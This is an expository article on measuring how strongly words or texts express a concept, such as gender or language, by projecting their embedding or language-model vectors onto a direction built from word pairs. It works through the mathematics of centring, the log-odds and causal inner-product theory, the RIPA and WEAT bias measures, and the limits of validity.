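# Measuring concepts in words and texts by projection onto a concept direction

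## How a word or a text gets a score on a concept direction

Projection onto a concept direction measures how far a word or a text leans towards one side of a contrast, such as Spanish rather than French or female rather than male. It works on vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words and texts in language software. A researcher takes a few pairs of words that differ in the contrast, such as "king" and "queen", and uses their vectors to compute a direction from one side to the other. The score of another word or text is how far along this direction its vector lies. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) used such scores in *The Geometry of Culture* to follow the associations of gender and class through a century of American publishing. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) used them in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* to pick out sentences about environmental, social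 and governance matters in company reports and news articles.

The arithmetic for computing a score is short. Most of the dispute is about whether the score measures the concept or something that tends to occur with it.

### Origins

Psychologists used scales of this kind long before word vectors existed. In the semantic differential, which Charles Osgood described in 1952, respondents place a word between two opposites, for example by judging whether "dictator" is closer to "smooth" or to "rough". Osgood found that three factors explained much of the variation across all his scales: good against bad, powerful against weak, and lively against sluggish. As Kozlowski and colleagues point out, word vectors give positions on comparable scales without interviews, so the method can be applied to people who can't be interviewed, such as the writers of a past century. One set of vectors also works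 for any number of scales, whereas Osgood had to survey each separately. But because the positions are computed, researchers have to show that they agree with the answers respondents would have given.

The vector version grew out of word analogies. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) reported that subtracting the vector of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is then roughly the step from "king" to "queen", and a step that recurs across word pairs can serve as an axis. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) projected occupations onto the difference between "she" and "he" and found homemaker, nurse and receptionist at one extreme and maestro and skipper at the other. It then combined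 ten such pairs into a single gender direction. *SemAxis* (2018) built 732 axes from pairs of opposites in the word database ConceptNet. In language models, the same idea is called the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using that term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

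### Words and texts as vectors

A representation is the vector, or list of numbers, that a model or an embedding method assigns to a word or a text. A vector of 300 numbers is a point in 300-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point, so it has a length and a direction, and two vectors have an angle between them.

The oldest kind of representation used here is the word embedding, which gives each word one fixed vector learned from the words that occur near it in a corpus. The skip-gram method, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) refined in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, adjusts the vectors until each word's vector is good at predicting the words nearby. Words that occur in similar contexts therefore end up with vectors that are close together, even if the words never occur near each other. "Doctor" and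 "lawyer", for example, both occur near "work" and "job". Kozlowski and colleagues explain gender associations by the same mechanism. Each context that "nurse" shares with "she" or "her" moves its vector slightly towards the feminine words, and each context that "engineer" shares with "his" or "him" moves its vector towards the masculine words. The embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied has 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and terms, learned from Google News. Since a word has only one vector, the same 300 numbers represent every use of "man", including the noun, the exclamation and the verb in "man the station".

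A language model works with two further kinds of vector. From the text so far it computes a context embedding, which is different for every text and from which it predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It also holds a fixed unembedding vector for each token that could come next. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the context embedding of a text x as λ(x) and the unembedding vector of a token y as γ(y). The probability of y is then

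P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′ in the vocabulary. The dot product λ(x) · γ(y) is the token's score, and the rest of the formula, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. LLaMA-2, the model in their experiments, has 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers. An unembedding vector is like a word embedding in that it stays the same from text to text, but it exists for tokens only. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so it has no unembedding vector for the whole word.

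The context embedding comes from the model's last layer. Earlier layers also produce a vector for every token of the text, and many researchers score texts there. To get a single vector for the text, they either take the last token's vector or average the vectors of all tokens. These choices can change the result, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a concept's direction is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the data.

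### From pairs to a direction

The method starts from counterfactual pairs, which are two words or texts meant to differ in only one concept. Park and colleagues used 35 pairs for French against Spanish, such as "année" and "año", and 11 for male against female, such as "actor" and "actress". *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) studies sentiment using pairs of texts, each with a pleased message and an annoyed message about the same topic.

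Call the members of pair i aᵢ and bᵢ, and suppose there are n pairs. Subtract within each pair, average the differences, and divide the average by its own length:

v = (1/n) Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ),  u = v / ‖v‖.

The vector u is the concept direction. Subtraction removes what the two words in a pair share. For example, "king" and "queen" are both royal, and this cancels to the extent that their vectors express it equally. Averaging is needed because the difference between any single pair also reflects things other than the concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why the differences between gendered words are not parallel in practice: different pairs carry different biases, words have unrelated meanings ("grandfather" can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, but "grandmother" has no such use), and word counts in any finite corpus vary by chance. Averaging reduces these effects and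 keeps what the pairs have in common. (Their own gender direction is the first principal component of the ten differences, the main axis along which they vary, rather than the mean.) The order of subtraction determines the sign, so with "queen" minus "king" a higher score means more female.

Two related methods don't need pairs. A difference of means subtracts the average representation of one class from that of the other; if the classes consist of matched pairs, the result is exactly the vector v above. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled representations to predict the concept, and its direction is perpendicular to the boundary between the classes. Hazenoot and colleagues trained probes on sentences that expert annotators had labelled as about a topic or not.

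### The score, and what happens to length

For two vectors a and b with n entries each, the dot product is

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ.

The length of a vector is ‖a‖ = √(a · a). The projection score of a word or text with representation w is its dot product with the unit-length concept direction,

s(w) = w · u = (w · v) / ‖v‖,

and the cosine is the dot product divided by both lengths,

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖).

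The dot product is proportional to the lengths of both w, the vector being scored, and v, the concept direction. The projection score is proportional only to the length of w, and the cosine depends on neither length. When all word vectors have length one, as in the work of Kozlowski and colleagues and Bolukbasi and colleagues, the projection score and the cosine are equal. For language models they usually differ. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), a study that uses simulated agents, projects the last token's vector onto a unit-length direction without rescaling the vector, so its length affects the score.

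In an invented two-dimensional example, let "man" be (1, 2), "woman" (3, 2), "king" (1, 5) and "queen" (3, 6). The pair differences are (2, 0) and (2, 1). Their mean is v = (2, 0.5), with length √4.25, about 2.06, so u is about (0.97, 0.24). Two words that were not used to make the direction are "nurse" at (2.5, 3) and "engineer" at (1.5, 3). The dot product of "nurse" with v is 2 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5, so its score is 6.5 / 2.06, or about 3.15. For "engineer" the dot product is 4.5 and the score is about 2.18. The table includes all six words. Its columns headed "centred" use vectors with the average of the four pair words subtracted.

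| Word | Vector | Projection | Centred projection | Cosine | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 2) | 1.46 | −1.39 | 0.65 | −0.69 |
| woman | (3, 2) | 3.40 | +0.55 | 0.94 | +0.27 |
| king | (1, 5) | 2.18 | −0.67 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| queen | (3, 6) | 4.37 | +1.52 | 0.65 | +0.62 |
| nurse | (2.5, 3) | 3.15 | +0.30 | 0.81 | +0.34 |
| engineer | (1.5, 3) | 2.18 | −0.67 | 0.65 | −0.74 |

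Before centring, "man", "engineer" and "queen" all have the same cosine because their vectors point the same way from zero and differ only in length, which doesn't affect the cosine. "Queen" has a far higher projection than the other two.

With real embeddings, the choice of rule also matters. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, compared projection onto a single unit-length pair difference with a rule that subtracts two cosines, cos(w, m) − cos(w, f), where m and f are the male and the female word. Across words, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92. But when they added a third rule, based on counting a word's nearest neighbours, agreement among the three was rather low for most individual words. Changing the rule will therefore probably preserve a broad ranking of words, but it may change a conclusion about a particular word.

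All of this uses the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues replace it with a causal inner product, which defines angles and lengths so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular.

### Where zero lies

Both uncentred projections in the example are positive. If a positive score were taken to mean female, "engineer" would count as a female word, and so would "man". This happens because a projection of zero need not be neutral between male and female. Centring corrects this by subtracting an average representation c from each vector before projecting, so the score becomes (w − c) · u. In the example, the average of the four pair words is (2, 3.75), and its projection is 2.85. Subtracting 2.85 from the uncentred projections gives +0.30 for "nurse" and −0.67 for "engineer".

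Real vectors have the same problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" and "female" both lie on the female side of their gender direction, with "female" further out. They guessed that phrases such as "male nurse" might be responsible. For unembedding vectors, the zero point is provably arbitrary. Adding the same vector β to every γ(y) changes every token's logit by the same amount, λ(x) · β, which the softmax cancels. As Park and colleagues note, this leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so training does not determine the zero point. The concept direction also stays the same, because β cancels in every pair difference, but the score of a single unembedding vector can change.

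Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, describe each vector in a language model's inner layers as an offset common to all words plus a component specific to the word. They observe that the offset dominates the cosines unless the vectors are centred, so they subtract the mean over 100 baseline words, among them "gondola" and "knowledge".

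Centring subtracts the same constant from every word's projection score, so it doesn't change the rankings or the differences between words. But it can change how words rank by cosine. In the table, "engineer" has a higher cosine than "king" before centring and a lower one after. With either measure, the sign of a centred score depends on which words were averaged. If the average had come from only "nurse" and "engineer", those two words would have scored +0.49 and −0.49. A positive score means "more female than the average of the reference set", so centred scores should be reported with the reference set used.

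### Three bodies of text behind one number

A projection score depends on three sets of text. The training corpus is the text from which the representations were learned, the estimation set is the word pairs or labelled texts used to compute the direction, and the scored texts are the words or texts to which the measure is applied. For Bolukbasi and colleagues, these were Google News, ten gender pairs and, in one of their summary measures, 327 occupation words. When Park and colleagues tested their French–Spanish direction, the training corpus was LLaMA-2's two trillion training tokens, 90% of them English. The estimation set was 35 translation pairs, and the scored texts were passages of random length from the French and Spanish Wikipedias.

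The score can change with the training corpus, the pairs that define the axis, or the texts being scored. A different corpus gives "nurse" a different vector, which helps a historian comparing two periods but is a problem for someone seeking a general fact about English. Different pairs change the direction of the axis. Scoring different texts leaves the vectors and the axis unchanged, but a direction that sorts one kind of text well may sort another badly.

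The amount of overlap among the three also matters. The pair words in the example are bound to score as expected on a direction made from them, so Park and colleagues left each pair out of the average when checking whether it lined up with the direction. Hazenoot and colleagues tested their probe on sentences not used in training, but these came from the same collection as the training sentences. A phrase that goes with a topic throughout that collection would help the probe in both training and testing, without anyone noticing that the probe relied on it.

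### What the number has to show

A score such as +0.30 measures gender association only if such scores vary with gender association, a property called validity. The weaker form of validity requires only that texts with the concept score higher than texts without it. Most uses of the score assume a stronger form, in which more of the concept gives a higher score. Hazenoot and colleagues had only yes-or-no labels for their company sentences, so they left comparing the scores with human gradings of degree to later work.

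The score may also reflect an off-target concept. In the example, suppose the horizontal coordinate is gender and the vertical one is social rank. "Queen" lies one unit higher than "king", so the average difference tilts upwards by about 14 degrees and the score partly reflects rank. "Woman" and "queen" are equally female by construction, yet "queen" scores almost a full point more. Linear probes can also pick up off-target concepts from their labelled texts. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to use maleness as a sign of French, whereas a direction from counterfactual pairs would not. That holds only if the pairs differ in a single concept, whereas "king" and "queen" in the example also differ in rank.

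Du and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which a measure gives consistent results under varying conditions. They distinguish agreement between repeated training runs (test–retest reliability), agreement between scoring rules, which they treat like agreement between human raters, and agreement among the words or pairs that go into one measure (internal consistency). A common check for directions is to split the estimation set in half, compute a direction from each half, and take the cosine between them. In the example, with one pair per half, the two directions are 27 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.89. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* keeps all messages on a topic in the same half, because a topic shared between the halves would inflate the agreement.

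A score can be ambiguous even when its direction is highly reproducible. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed directions for 1,036 concepts from stories written for each side of a contrast. In one model, the direction for warmth against coldness had a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy against indifference. Split-half estimates showed that the two directions were distinct, since for every concept the gap to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. But a text that moves one unit along the empathy direction still gains 0.943 on warmth, so a reader can't tell from the warmth score alone which of the two has changed.

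## Theory: when a projection measures a concept

If a warmth score also rises with empathy, it is unclear what the projection measures. Park and colleagues used the softmax formula to prove an exact result for the context embeddings of a language model. If all the word pairs used to define a direction differ along that direction, the projection of a context embedding onto it is proportional to the log-odds of one word of a pair against the other as the next token. The result does not apply to some uses of the method, such as scoring single words.

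### The score as log-odds

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a factor that one can change while leaving everything else alone. They assume that each word settles the value of the concept, so "king" always counts as male. Their condition on the model is that the unembedding vectors of every counterfactual pair (a, b) differ by a positive multiple of the same vector:

γ(b) − γ(a) = αu, with α > 0.

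Here u is the concept direction with length one, so α is the length of the difference for that pair. It may vary from pair to pair, but the direction may not. For any text x, it follows that

log [P(b | x) / P(a | x)] = λ(x) · γ(b) − λ(x) · γ(a)

= λ(x) · (γ(b) − γ(a))

= α (λ(x) · u).

The first line holds because the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio, and because the logarithm undoes the exponential. The last line uses the condition on the pairs. The expression in brackets at the end is the projection score.

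Suppose a text scores 0.2. For a pair whose constant α is 5, the log-odds are 1, so the probability of the second word, given that the next token is one of the two, is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. For a pair whose constant is 10, the log-odds are 2 and the probability is 0.88. The probability for a given score therefore depends on the pair. For every pair, however, a text with a higher score has higher odds for the second word, and a score of zero means even odds. Context scores thus have a natural zero, unlike the scores of unembedding vectors, and centring the context scores would move it.

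The odds compare only two words. They are 2.7 to 1 whether the model gives "queen" 73% and "king" 27%, or 0.73% and 0.27%. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that the log-odds can stay constant while the probabilities change greatly, because the softmax also assigns probability to every other token.

The odds also describe the next word, which may not match the subject of the text. After "She was proud of her husband, the", a good model should favour "king" over "queen", so a text about a woman gets a male score. Language is an easier case because a French passage usually continues in French, and the language direction separated French from Spanish passages.

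### When the pairs do not line up

The condition on the pairs is very strong. If it held exactly, every pair would reach even odds in the same texts. And if the log-odds of "queen" over "king" were twice those of "actress" over "actor" in one text, they would be twice as large in all texts. Real models are far from meeting this condition. Park and colleagues found that, for 26 of 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, pair differences align with their concept's direction better than the differences between 100,000 random word pairs do. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part, as in "bus" and "seats". This is much weaker evidence than the parallel differences that the theorem requires.

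Fortunately, the score keeps a meaning without the condition. The vector v is the average of the pair differences, so its dot product with the context embedding is the average of the log-odds:

λ(x) · v = (1/n) Σ log [P(bᵢ | x) / P(aᵢ | x)].

This is true of any list of pairs, even if they are far from parallel, and dividing by the length of v gives the score. Without the parallel condition, though, the average may not show which word the model prefers in a given pair. For example, if two pairs have log-odds of +3 and −1, the average is +1, so the score is female even though the model prefers the male word in the second pair. A pair outside the list could behave differently again. If the parallel condition held, the choice of pairs would not matter.

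The theorem also applies only at the last layer, where the model computes the softmax, and Park and colleagues did not extend it to earlier layers. A projection at an earlier layer may still measure the concept, but no formula connects it to the model's predictions.

### Why training leaves angles and lengths open

The theorem applies to the inner product of a context embedding and a difference of unembedding vectors. It does not cover scoring a word, because the word's vector and the direction then both come from the unembedding vectors, and training does not determine the angles between those.

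Replacing each unembedding vector γ(y) by Aγ(y) and each context embedding λ(x) by (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x), where A is any invertible matrix and ᵀ denotes the transpose, leaves their dot products unchanged, so every token keeps its probability. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions of the model. But A can change almost any angle between two unembedding vectors.

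Suppose a vocabulary has only four words, with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (0, 1) and "reine" at (1, 1). The first coordinate is gender and the second is language. Now let A add the second coordinate to the first. "Roi" moves to (1, 1) and "reine" to (2, 1), while the two English words don't move. The step from male to female is still (1, 0), but the step from English to French is now (1, 1), so the angle between the two concept directions has shrunk from 90 to 45 degrees. A context embedding of (0.2, 0.3) becomes (0.2, 0.1). The log-odds are still 0.2 for "queen" over "king" and 0.3 for "roi" over "king", so the model's predictions don't change.

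The change can alter the length of a concept direction, which multiplies all the texts' scores on that concept by the same factor and keeps their order. Otherwise the texts' scores stay the same. Words' scores can change in other ways. For example, the ordinary projection of "roi" onto the gender direction was 0 and is now 1, the same as for "queen".

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) accepts that the angles between a trained model's vectors are a fact about that model. It adds that this fact should be attributed only to that training run until someone shows that it recurs in others.

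### The causal inner product

Training doesn't determine how to measure angles between directions, so Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. They call this a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary each freely without changing the other. Gender and English versus French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English versus French and English versus Russian are not separable, because a word can't be French and Russian at once.

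Finding it directly would require reliable directions for thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the word scores of separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary when every token is equally likely to be drawn. For example, knowing that a randomly drawn word is French would help little in predicting whether it refers to a man or a woman.

The derivation starts from the general form of an inner product, ⟨p, q⟩ = p · Mq, where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix. The ordinary dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix I. Suppose the model has d dimensions and the directions g₁, …, g_d of d mutually separable concepts form a basis. Let G be the matrix whose columns are these directions.

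1. The directions are perpendicular and have length one under the new rule, so GᵀMG = I. Hence M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. The score of a word y on concept i is gᵢ · Mγ(y). By the assumption, the scores on different concepts are uncorrelated, so GᵀM Cov(γ) MG is a diagonal matrix. Call it D⁻¹.
3. Step 1 implies GᵀM = G⁻¹. Substituting this in step 2 gives Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.
4. Setting D = I turns the right-hand side into GGᵀ, which is M⁻¹. Therefore M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

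The inner product of p and q is ⟨p, q⟩ = p · Cov(γ)⁻¹q, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Anyone with access to the model can compute this matrix.

In the four-word vocabulary after the change, the covariance matrix has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Under this rule the gender step (1, 0) and the language step (1, 1) have an inner product of zero, so they are perpendicular again. The table gives the gender scores of the words in the changed version.

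| Word | Vector before the change | Vector after | Ordinary score after | Causal score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| roi | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The ordinary score mixes gender with language, while the causal score is the same for "king" and "roi" and the same for "queen" and "reine".

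### How far to trust the inner product

The diagonal matrix D has d free entries (4,096 in LLaMA-2), and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. Its inverse contains the variances of the word scores, so setting D = I means assuming that every concept in the basis varies equally across the vocabulary. The choice of D affects how scores on different concepts compare and the angles of directions outside the basis, but not the ranking of words on any one concept in the basis, because Cov(γ)⁻¹gᵢ points the same way for every D, by the formula in step 3.

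The assumption about vocabulary matters more. It applies to the list of tokens, not to running text, where Park and colleagues acknowledge that separable concepts may well be correlated. But the list can be unbalanced too. If the invented vocabulary had no "reine", the rule would put gender and language at 60 degrees instead of 90. LLaMA-2's list also includes many word fragments, some of which are whole words themselves. The French words "bas" and "est" are also pieces of "basil" and "estuary", so each has a single vector for both uses. Park and colleagues say they could not remove this source of noise.

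They tested the rule on 27 concepts and found most pairs of directions nearly perpendicular. The exceptions were largely between related concepts, such as related verb forms or language pairs. In LLaMA-2, the ordinary dot product did almost as well, which surprised them. It failed mainly on the contrast between common and rare words, whose direction overlapped with those of many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, only the causal dot product showed a sensible pattern. Results for the ordinary dot product in one model are therefore weak evidence about another.

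Near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence by themselves. Yao and colleagues cite Golechha and colleagues' objection that random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and that multiplying by an inverse covariance can make directions nearly perpendicular.

One fixed inner product may not suit every text. Park and colleagues (2026) measure the distance between two context embeddings by how much the model's predictions differ. For small steps, this distance is determined by the covariance of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its probability given the text. When the model splits nearly all its probability between "father" and "uncle", this covariance contains hardly any variation in gender, although the covariance over the whole vocabulary contains plenty. The two covariances agree when λ(x) = 0, where every token is equally probable.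 The fixed causal inner product is therefore exact in that case, but the model's predictions on real texts are usually far from uniform.

### One vector for texts, another for words

Scoring texts and scoring words require different vectors for the same concept. A text's score is the dot product of its context embedding with g, the direction from the word pairs. A word's score is the dot product of its unembedding vector with Cov(γ)⁻¹g. In the example, the two vectors are (1, 0) and (4, −4), which are 45 degrees apart. The second is perpendicular to the language step (1, 1), so being French no longer raises a word's gender score.

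The vector for scoring words has the same form as a context embedding, so one can also add it to a context embedding to make the model favour female words. Park and colleagues define such a vector independently, using pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Switching from one text to the other must change the model's probabilities for gender, but not its probabilities for any separable concept given the gender. Park and colleagues prove that the vector between the embeddings of two such texts has a positive dot product with the gender direction from word pairs and a zero dot product with the direction of every separable concept. Under the causal inner product, multiplying the word-pair direction by M gives this vector.

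Text pairs that meet the definition are hard to find, so Park and colleagues computed the vector from words instead. Researchers who average the differences between texts are in effect estimating the vector for changing a text, and the theorem doesn't cover using that vector to score texts.

### Whether word pairs keep out correlated concepts

Park and colleagues argue that a direction from word pairs, unlike a probe, would not pick up maleness from French texts that are mostly about men, and they suggest that it is therefore a kind of ideal probe. Suppose 70% of the French texts in a collection and 50% of the Spanish ones are about men, and the rest are about women. The French mean minus the Spanish mean is then the language difference plus a fifth of the difference between texts about men and texts about women. The pair "année" and "año" avoids this error because neither word refers to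 a man or a woman.

The argument assumes that the words in each pair differ in only one concept, which is hard to ensure even with care. Park and colleagues' pairs for common against rare words include "bad" and "terrible", which also differ in strength. If the rarer word is usually the stronger one, averaging over more pairs does not remove the error. The argument also assumes that the pair differences are parallel, since otherwise the direction depends on which pairs are on the list. Finally, it assumes that each token's vector represents the intended word, which may not be true for tokens such as "bas" and "est".

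Even if all of this holds, the argument covers only the direction, and the score also depends on the text. A model trained on many stories about female nurses may well predict "she" after "The nurse said that". The text then gets a female gender score, which is correct as a measure of the model's prediction but wrong as a measure of the text's content, because the nurse's gender is not stated. This correlation enters through the context embedding, so no choice of pairs can remove it. Experiments are needed to show whether scores follow such correlates in practice.

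Probes must meet a similar requirement. In their 2026 work on steering, Park and colleagues assume that all context embeddings with the same probe score have the same probability of the concept, whatever else they express. They call this requirement stringent and note that a probe trained on a finite set of texts is not guaranteed to meet it on other texts.

### What a projection means for word embeddings

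A similar formula connects projections to word counts in older word embeddings, even though these have no softmax over next tokens at scoring time. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) derived it in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* for a common version of skip-gram that uses negative sampling.

The method learns two vectors for every word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that training pushes the dot product of a word vector w and a neighbour vector x′ towards

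w · x′ = log [p(w, x) / (p(w) p(x))] − constant,

where p(w, x) is the probability of finding the two words together. The logarithm is their pointwise mutual information, which is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Take "woman" as x and "man" as y, and subtract. The constant and p(w) cancel, which leaves

w · (x′ − y′) = log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)].

If each neighbour vector is the same multiple κ of the corresponding word vector, one can replace x′ − y′ by κ(x − y). Dividing by the length of x − y then gives the projection score:

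w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖ = log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)] / (κ ‖x − y‖).

Ethayarajh and colleagues call this score the relational inner product association, or RIPA. When there are several pairs, they take the first principal component of the differences as the direction.

Suppose "nurse" makes up 3 in every 1,000 words near "woman" and 1 in every 1,000 near "man". The logarithm of the ratio is 1.10, so with κ = 1 and a pair difference of length 2, the score is 0.55. As in the language-model theorem, the score is a log-ratio multiplied by a constant that depends on the pair. But a context embedding scores zero when "queen" and "king" are equally probable, while "nurse" scores zero when it makes up the same share of the words near "woman" as of those near "man". The formula therefore already corrects for any difference in how common "woman" and "man" are.

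The derivation applies only to vectors at their original lengths. Bolukbasi et al. and Kozlowski et al. rescaled their vectors to length one, so the derivation does not relate their projections to the counts.

### Why Ethayarajh and colleagues reject WEAT

The main alternative was the word embedding association test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each target word, it takes the average cosine with one set of attribute words, such as male ones, and subtracts the average cosine with another set, such as female ones. The effect size is the difference in the mean of these values between two groups of target words, such as science words and art words, divided by the standard deviation of the values.

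Part of Ethayarajh and colleagues' objection concerns word frequency. The squared length of a word's vector is roughly linear in the logarithm of the word's frequency. Suppose a target word of length one has a dot product of 1 with both attribute words, so it is equally associated with both. If the attribute vectors have lengths 2 and 2.5, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, and WEAT gives a preference of 0.1. This hardly matters for "man" and "woman", which are about equally frequent, but it might matter for "pleasant" and "unpleasant".

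They also show that the effect size can be meaningless for very small groups. With one target word in each group, the standard deviation is always half the absolute difference between the two values, so the effect size is 2 or −2 however small the difference. In WEAT, "door" scored as significantly more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they were "man" and "woman". The raw differences were only 0.021 and 0.071.

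The proof about effect sizes applies to groups of one word, but Caliskan and co-workers compared larger groups. The reversal for "door" is also weaker evidence against WEAT in particular than it seems, because when all vectors have length one, WEAT's value for a single pair of attribute words equals the RIPA score times the length of the pair difference, so the two always have the same sign. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that RIPA is robust to the choice of pair, but only if the pairs have roughly the same difference vector, and the reversal suggests that "masculine" and "feminine" don't differ in the way "man" and "woman" do. RIPA's link to the counts is a stronger argument for it.

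One can check that link by computing the right-hand side of the formula from a corpus and the left-hand side from the vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues did so with Wikipedia and ten gender pairs. The table gives the average strength of the gender association, ignoring its sign.

| Words | From the corpus | From the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 randomly chosen neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 68 words with a gender stereotype | 0.253 | 0.450 |
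| 164 words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 |

The corpus counts and the vectors agree on average for neutral words, but the vectors exaggerate the association for the words that most interest researchers. "Nurse" scores 0.190 on the female side in the corpus and 1.047 in the vectors. "Architect" changes sides, from slightly female in the corpus to male in the vectors. The exaggeration probably occurs because a low-dimensional embedding cannot reproduce all the counts, and shared contexts then draw words closer together than the counts warrant. A projection score for such a word therefore can't be read as a count of the words that appear near it, though the formula explains where much of the score comes from.

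### Concepts without an opposite

Pairs work for concepts with two sides, but "animal" has no natural opposite, so no list of pairs defines it. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to concepts without opposites in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They represent a feature such as "is an animal" by a vector, and a category with several members by a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. A category made up of mammals, birds and fish would be a triangle with one corner for each. They estimated vectors in the models Gemma and LLaMA-3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary database.

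*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) explains, in a summary of the result, that the vector for a feature has a definite length as well as a direction. This suggests that all animal words should have about the same score on the vector for "animal". If so, the score can show whether a word is an animal word, but a higher score among animal words would not mean "more of an animal".

Membership also requires a cut-off. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, models the probability that an object has an attribute as

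1 / (1 + exp(−k(s − τ))),

where s is the projection score, τ a threshold for that attribute and k the sharpness of the boundary. With a threshold of 0.3 and a sharpness of 10, a score of 0.3 gives a probability of 0.5 and a score of 0.5 gives 0.88. Each attribute has its own threshold. If one vector c scores exactly at the threshold on every attribute, subtracting c from all the representations puts every threshold at zero. Such a vector always exists when the attribute directions are linearly independent. Subtracting the average of some reference words, the usual form of centring, need not produce it. Xiong also objects that the 2025 theory defines a category only by listing its members, and leaves out attributes such as having feathers that make something a bird.

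According to the 2025 theory, levels of a hierarchy correspond to perpendicular vectors. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a similar hierarchy from how often words occur near one another, and finds that the concept directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular. A hierarchical pattern in the vectors therefore doesn't prove that the model represents its concepts separately, because corpus statistics can also produce one.

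### Reading directions and writing directions

The vector that puts a concept into a representation and the vector that reads it out can differ much more than in the four-word example. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) study this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* They write the representation of a text as a sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where zⱼ is the strength of feature j and aⱼ is its writing direction. Reading feature i with a vector bᵢ gives

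z₁(bᵢ · a₁) + z₂(bᵢ · a₂) + … + zₘ(bᵢ · aₘ).

This equals zᵢ if bᵢ · aᵢ is 1 and all the other dot products are zero. For example, the reading direction for "cat" has to be perpendicular to the writing direction for "happy". The writing directions for "cat" and "happy" needn't be perpendicular to each other.

Garg and colleagues prove that the reading and writing directions of the same feature can be almost perpendicular. In their construction, a feature's two directions have a part in common that belongs to that feature alone. All the writing directions also share one large component, and all the reading directions share another, perpendicular to the first. If each feature's own part has length 1 and each shared component has length 3, the reading and writing directions of a feature have a cosine of 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees, yet the reading is correct. The writing directions of two unrelated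 features have a cosine of 0.9.

A text can score high on a feature's writing direction without having that feature. In the construction, a text with only the intended feature, at strength 1, scores 3.16 on that feature's writing direction, while a text with only an unrelated feature scores 2.85. Centring helps only if all texts have about the same total strength of features, because the shared component is then a constant. Averages of text differences estimate writing directions, so scores based on them could in principle have the same error.

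The construction shows what is possible, but real models need not resemble it, and it requires long vectors. Garg and colleagues also prove that if no reading or writing vector is much longer than 1, the two must point in nearly the same direction. With lengths of at most 1.1 and perfect reading, their cosine is at least 0.83. In Park and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the difference between two average context embeddings worked as a probe, so the two directions were evidently close enough for this.

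A feature may also be present in linear form without being readable by any projection. Garg and colleagues consider m features, of which at most k are active in any one text. A non-linear procedure can recover the features from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). Projections need at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, which grows almost as fast as k². When texts express many features at once, a representation can therefore have enough dimensions for a non-linear procedure but far too few for projections, which interfere with one another.

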